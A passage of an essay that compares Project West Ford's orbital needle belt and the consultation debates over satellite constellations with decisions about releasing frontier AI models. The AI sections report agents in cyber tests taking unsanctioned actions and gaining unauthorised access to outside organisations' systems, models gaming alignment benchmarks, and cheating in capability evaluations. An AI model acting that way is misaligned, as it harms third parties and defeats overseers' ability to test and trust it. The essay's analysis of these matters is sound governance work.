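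Starlink has been a civilian test of the consultation clause in Article IX. In December 2021, China complained to the UN that Starlink satellites had twice come dangerously close to its space station. It cited Article V, which deals with dangers to astronauts, and did not request consultation under Article IX. Astronomers have not relied much on the consultation clause either. *Concerns about ground based astronomical observations* (2020) describes an appeal, signed by thousands of astronomers, that cites Article IX for its words on harmful contamination.

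Consultation has happened by other routes. The US Federal Communications Commission has begun requiring operators of low-orbit constellations to reach coordination agreements with NASA and the National Science Foundation. In 2022 the IAU set up a centre, the IAU CPS, that works with companies to make satellites fainter. The centre reported in its *Call to Protect the Dark and Quiet Sky from Harmful Interference* (2024) that SpaceX's newer satellites were less visible than those of 2019, but that no method had yet brought a satellite down to the recommended brightness. Even if states did consult under the treaty, it would not settle the dispute because, as the centre notes, it gives priority to neither astronomy nor satellite services.

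The results since then have been poor. Mallama and Cole (2025), in *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU*, compared measurements of five constellations with two of the centre's limits. A higher magnitude means a fainter object, and the limit for protecting research is magnitude 7. Nearly all the satellites were brighter than that, and most were also brighter than magnitude 6, roughly the faintest the naked eye can see. In October 2026, Rayworth, Vida and colleagues (2026) still described the breach as systematic in *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits*. The limits are recommendations, so ignoring them does not in itself break the treaty.

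Radio astronomers have firmer legal support in the Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union, which oblige every station to avoid harmful interference. *SNIFFLES I* (2026) bases its case on these regulations, but they protect only part of the spectrum that radio astronomers use. They also cap the data a radio telescope may lose to satellites at 2 per cent for one constellation and 5 per cent for all constellations combined. According to IAU CPS, however, no procedure divides the 5 per cent among operators.

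Constellations differ from West Ford in ways that make consultation harder. Private companies run most of them under state supervision, and Barentine, who works with the IAU's centre, notes that many design details affecting brightness are trade secrets. The harm also builds up gradually. *Space Sustainability* reports 12,812 active payloads in orbit in 2025, and no single launch caused the crowding. IAU CPS cites an estimate that satellites and debris together may already make the night sky about 10 per cent brighter than its natural level. West Ford's belt added about 4 per cent at its brightest, for a few days. West Ford never went beyond a test, whereas constellations are already in full operation.

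### When the most optimistic actor decides

Article IX leaves the decision with whoever plans the act. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives a general reason to distrust that arrangement, even when everyone means well. Suppose several actors could each carry out a project that would affect them all. Each wants to go ahead only if the project would do more good than harm, but each may misjudge its value. If they act independently, the project happens as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile, so whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

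Let the true value of the project be −1, so that it does more harm than good. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor wrongly sees a positive value if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability p of about 0.16. With N actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

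Although nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, the chance that someone wrongly acts is 16 per cent with one actor, 29 per cent with two and 58 per cent with five. In one of the paper's examples, any of 20 countries could release sulphate particles to cool the planet. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one would wrongly do so is 97 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position share their evidence, demand a higher estimated value before acting, or defer to the group. If the five actors shared and averaged their estimates and went ahead only when the average was positive, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58 per cent to about 1 per cent. But requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. If the true value were +1 and each of the five had a veto, the chance that someone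 would block a good project would again be 58 per cent. In this model, pooling what people know therefore works better than letting anyone refuse.

West Ford fits this model poorly. In 1961 only the United States and the Soviet Union had launched satellites, so there were at most two possible actors. The American decision also went through several reviews, which should have worked somewhat like averaging. They worked less well than the formula suggests because the reviewers' errors were not independent. Liller, for example, had to take the density of the needles from Lincoln Laboratory. The United States was also seeking a military advantage as well as the common good. When one actor gets the benefit and others suffer the damage, a harmful project can go ahead even if everyone estimates its effects correctly.

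Another objection to the remedy is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly support a general rule of conforming to the group.

### Two readings of a harmless outcome

Since the belt did no measured harm, some people conclude that the protest was a false alarm. They have good evidence for the single test. Official reviewers had judged the test harmless more than a year before the IAU voted, and the 1963 measurements confirmed their judgment. But much of the protest was about larger belts, which nobody launched, so those fears were never tested.

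Others hold that the protest helped make the experiment safe. Scientific American reports that, after the 1961 dispute, managers changed some features of the project in response to astronomers. The order of events only partly supports this view. Lincoln Laboratory had fixed the basic design, including the short-lived orbit, by October 1960, so the public protests of 1961 cannot have produced it. According to Barentine, the group under Villard had privately urged a lifetime of "as few years as possible" in its report of 6 June 1960. But Lincoln Laboratory expected controversy from the start and might have chosen a short life without this advice.

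The best evidence of the astronomers' influence is the delay that Findlay's committee won in 1961, when the Air Force agreed to wait for a suitable rocket. Official advisers secured this delay, though the concern astronomers were expressing in several countries may have helped them.

The needles also changed between the launches. According to Barentine, the 1961 package held 350 million needles weighing 28 kilograms in total. The 480 million needles of 1963 weighed 19 kilograms, so each weighed half as much. If they were the same length, they were about 30 per cent thinner, and sunlight accelerated them about 40 per cent more. That would have brought them down sooner, but it is unclear whether astronomers influenced the change.

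Neither reading shows that the decision to launch was sound. A reckless experiment will often turn out well, so one good result is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose someone thinks an experiment is equally likely to carry a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent risk of serious harm. After one harmless trial, the probability of the lower risk rises only from 50 to 55 per cent.

A better test is whether the people who decided had good reasons at the time. They based their forecasts of the belt's brightness and lifetime on calculations that later measurements confirmed. They had much less reason to trust the dispenser. It partly failed in 1963, and by luck the failure made the belt fainter. A rocket error that left well-separated needles in a longer-lived orbit would have been a far more severe test of the astronomers' fears.

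## Whether the lesson applies to releasing frontier AI models

No published work appears to apply West Ford to artificial intelligence. Writers on AI governance more often look to nuclear weapons for a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that they cite ambitious early schemes for controlling nuclear technology to widen the range of AI policies people can imagine, even though most of the schemes failed. Such a precedent shows that people once took an idea seriously, but not that it would work for AI.

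West Ford may offer more, because its lesson is an argument whose premises can be compared with the facts about AI. Here the act is releasing a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The lesson's explicit premises are that the act affects outsiders and is hard to reverse. The lesson also depends on the unstated premises that someone can speak for those outsiders, that experts can check the main dangers beforehand, and that the actor can wait without serious harm.

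### Effects on people outside the decision

A frontier model can harm people who never use it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that whether anyone can misuse a model in these ways depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. The potential victims have no say in those safeguards and tests, and they could lose far more than the astronomers of 1961, who feared for their observations.

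Harm can also begin before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In those tests, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic informed the affected parties afterwards. West Ford's needles could affect nobody until the rocket left the ground, so astronomers could concentrate on the launch. With AI, consultation just before release would come too late for some of the people affected.

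Nearly every product affects outsiders, so this premise may not justify special treatment. The law usually handles such effects by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Many of the people AI puts at risk also benefit from it, whereas the needles offered astronomers very little. Amodei wants to preserve liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but thinks liability is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. A company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody to sue. The case for hearing outsiders in advance is therefore strongest for severe harms and much weaker for ordinary commercial ones.

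### Calling a model back

How reversible a release is depends mostly on its form. A developer that offers a hosted model runs it on computers it controls and can switch it off, which was never possible with the needles, although this doesn't undo what users have already done with the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can copy and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are out, with nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure.

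Unlike the separated needles, the copies also do not disappear over time. An open-weight model becomes somewhat less dangerous when software companies fix the flaws it could exploit. But if it can help someone make a weapon, it does not become safer when a better model is released a year later.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer repair the safeguards built into them, just as West Ford's dispenser could not be repaired after launch. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect might not last if someone with a copy of the model fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further. Open weights have the advantage that outsiders can examine the model without asking permission, which astronomers could not do with the classified dispenser.

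Developers can turn off a hosted model, which is a good argument against treating its release as irreversible, but doing so does not undo two effects of the release. Know-how spreads even if the weights stay private. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer that withdraws a dangerous hosted model may therefore gain only months before something similar is available to everyone. A release also puts pressure on rivals. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and turning off a model does not cancel the investments that competitors made in response to it.

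Even a model with no outside users could do something irreversible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's most capable models, makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from internal use. Open-weight release thus fits the premise better than West Ford did, while hosted release fits it mainly through its effects on competition and the spread of knowledge.

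### Who could speak for those affected

Astronomers were few, and they had the IAU, which could appoint a committee, pass a resolution and judge a technical paper. No comparable body represents everyone a frontier model might harm. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes, met in Seoul in 2026 to work on best practice in evaluation. It can advise on how to test a model, but it has no mandate from the public to decide how much risk is acceptable.

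The people to consult are easier to find for particular dangers. People who maintain widely used software know where it is fragile and would have to repair it after an attack, so they resemble the radio astronomers of 1961. Infectious disease specialists could play a similar role for biological risks. No group has as natural a claim to speak about the danger of people losing control of AI altogether, because that would affect everyone.

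Still, consultation can improve a decision without representing everyone. The Space Science Board's advisers had no mandate from the world's astronomers, yet they won the delay that kept the needles in a short-lived orbit. Preparing for an outside review also exposed a cybersecurity incident that Anthropic had overlooked. The company had found three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but missed a fourth, from January 2026. The missing transcripts turned up in August, while staff were assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

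Legitimacy is harder to provide than expertise. Governments can speak for their citizens, but most countries have no leading developer and little influence over the countries that do. They are in much the same position as the foreign astronomers who first heard of West Ford at Berkeley.

### Checking safety beforehand

The comparison with West Ford is weakest in how well the risk can be predicted. Specialists could calculate how long a needle would stay in orbit, but no comparable theory exists for the risk of losing control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but models may have learned during training to score well on these tests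 without behaving as intended elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* bases its case on judgments instead. It states that severe, pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, across many situations) is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it has. Small differences in such judgments can greatly change the estimated risk. If one reader puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 5 per cent and the chance that safeguards fail at 40 per cent, the risk of catastrophe from this source is at most 2 per cent. For a reader who prefers 1 per cent and 20 per cent, it is at most 0.2 per cent, and no agreed calculation can settle which reader is closer.

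In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the reassurance might not hold as the models improve, much as astronomers could learn little about a denser belt from the finding that one thin belt was harmless.

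In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

An AI model is also difficult to test because its behavior, unlike a needle's orbit, can change during a test. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that giving agents more computing power changed their measured ability, so a test with a low limit on computing power can underestimate what a model can do.

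Advance checks are still useful. Evaluators can test whether a model completes a particular simulated cyberattack, and if it does, that is solid evidence of danger, though a failure is poor evidence of safety. West Ford's dispenser was not fully predictable either, but its designers knew which questions mattered and could answer the most important one in public.

Secrecy makes outside checking harder still, as it did for West Ford. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This reason deserves more weight than it would have had in 1961, because faster competition is itself one of the dangers. But outside critics still have Goldberg's complaint that they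 cannot prove a risk without the data.

### What waiting costs

American commanders had urgent reasons to want a substitute for the ionosphere, but the belt went up two years later than planned. The delay caused no obvious harm because active satellites had by then made the belt largely unnecessary.

AI developers face closer competition. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. The company has hardly slowed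 down overall. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

How much time a delay gains depends on what other work continues during it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with a model of AI progress. In the model, the six-week training delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research went on. The 14-day wait postponed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. These are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a pause can set a company back considerably in the race while giving everyone else little extra time.

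The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, applies better to AI than to West Ford because several companies can now build frontier models. If one company withholds a model it judges too dangerous, another may release a similar one a few months later.

These companies' errors are probably not independent, though, because they use similar methods and tests. In the earlier example of five actors considering a harmful project, independent errors gave a 58 per cent chance that at least one would go ahead. If half the variance in each estimate comes from an error they all share, that chance falls to about 41 per cent. But averaging the five estimates then leaves about a 10 per cent chance of a mistaken decision, compared with 1 per cent when the errors were independent, because averaging cannot remove the shared error. Better evidence would help more than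 another opinion based on the same flawed tests. Companies also profit from releasing models, so some might go ahead even with accurate estimates.

### Notice, consultation and consent today

Developers now give a fair amount of notice. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, summaries of their tests and descriptions of their models' risks. The company wants federal law to also require regular risk reports and independent evaluation. But a document published on the day of release may come too late to count as notice in the West Ford sense.

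In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability. Those organisations could use it to secure their software (Epoch AI, 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*). This gave people likely to suffer from such models time and a tool to prepare, which the astronomers never had with West Ford. But Anthropic chose the recipients and kept the decision about wider release.

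Outside evaluators bring current practice closer to consultation. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have had employee-like access since October. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them, a power it had over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These evaluators have roughly the same role as Findlay's committee, with better access to the work and more freedom to publish. Neither company needs their approval to release a model.

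The European Union has something closer to a veto. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market. The Commission can object to a release, but developers don't need its approval beforehand. Its power is also limited to Europe, and restricting market access does not retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded.

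Amodei's November proposals would introduce prior consent, or something close to it, in the United States. A government could block a model's training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. The wait resembles the IAU's request for adequate time to study the evidence. Anthropic has volunteered only 14 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly inadequate.

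### Objections to outside approval

Delay can also harm people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. Holding back West Ford deprived almost nobody of anything so important, so the precedent may understate the harm of delaying AI. But that harm depends on what a rule forbids. The proposed waiting period would let doctors and scientists use a new model at once, provided they were not using it to build a stronger one. It would postpone later models and their benefits, though by months rather than years on Lifland's estimates.

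The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a broader version of the objection. It argues that if AI develops like earlier technologies, drastic measures designed to control superintelligence would make matters worse, and it recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. This is a serious argument against giving outsiders a broad veto, but only a weak one against consulting them, because independent tests reduce uncertainty and early warning helps people prepare.

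Approval rules may also favour the companies that help write them. Large developers can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue, and they know more about their own models than any regulator does. In a critique of OpenAI's proposed rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the plan specified preemption, the overriding of state laws, far more fully than measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. Anthropic's framework, as summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer and use a system of ratings and assignments to stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. Amodei also wants to keep states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. These provisions would help, but regulators would still need enough expertise to reach their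 own conclusions.

Lifland accepts that judgments about blocking a model will inevitably be contested while the science of risk is so poor. He still prefers giving government that power to leaving the decision to companies, because companies cannot be trusted to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Berkner's Board had less of a conflict of interest than a company judging its own product.

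Rivals who refuse to wait pose the hardest problem, and Purcell had raised a version of it over West Ford. A law requiring all American companies to wait removes much of the difficulty among them, but it does not bind China. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that export controls on advanced chips can help preserve it. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an international agreement. They disagree less about whether the United States could wait a few months without losing its lead than about whether such a wait would be enough.
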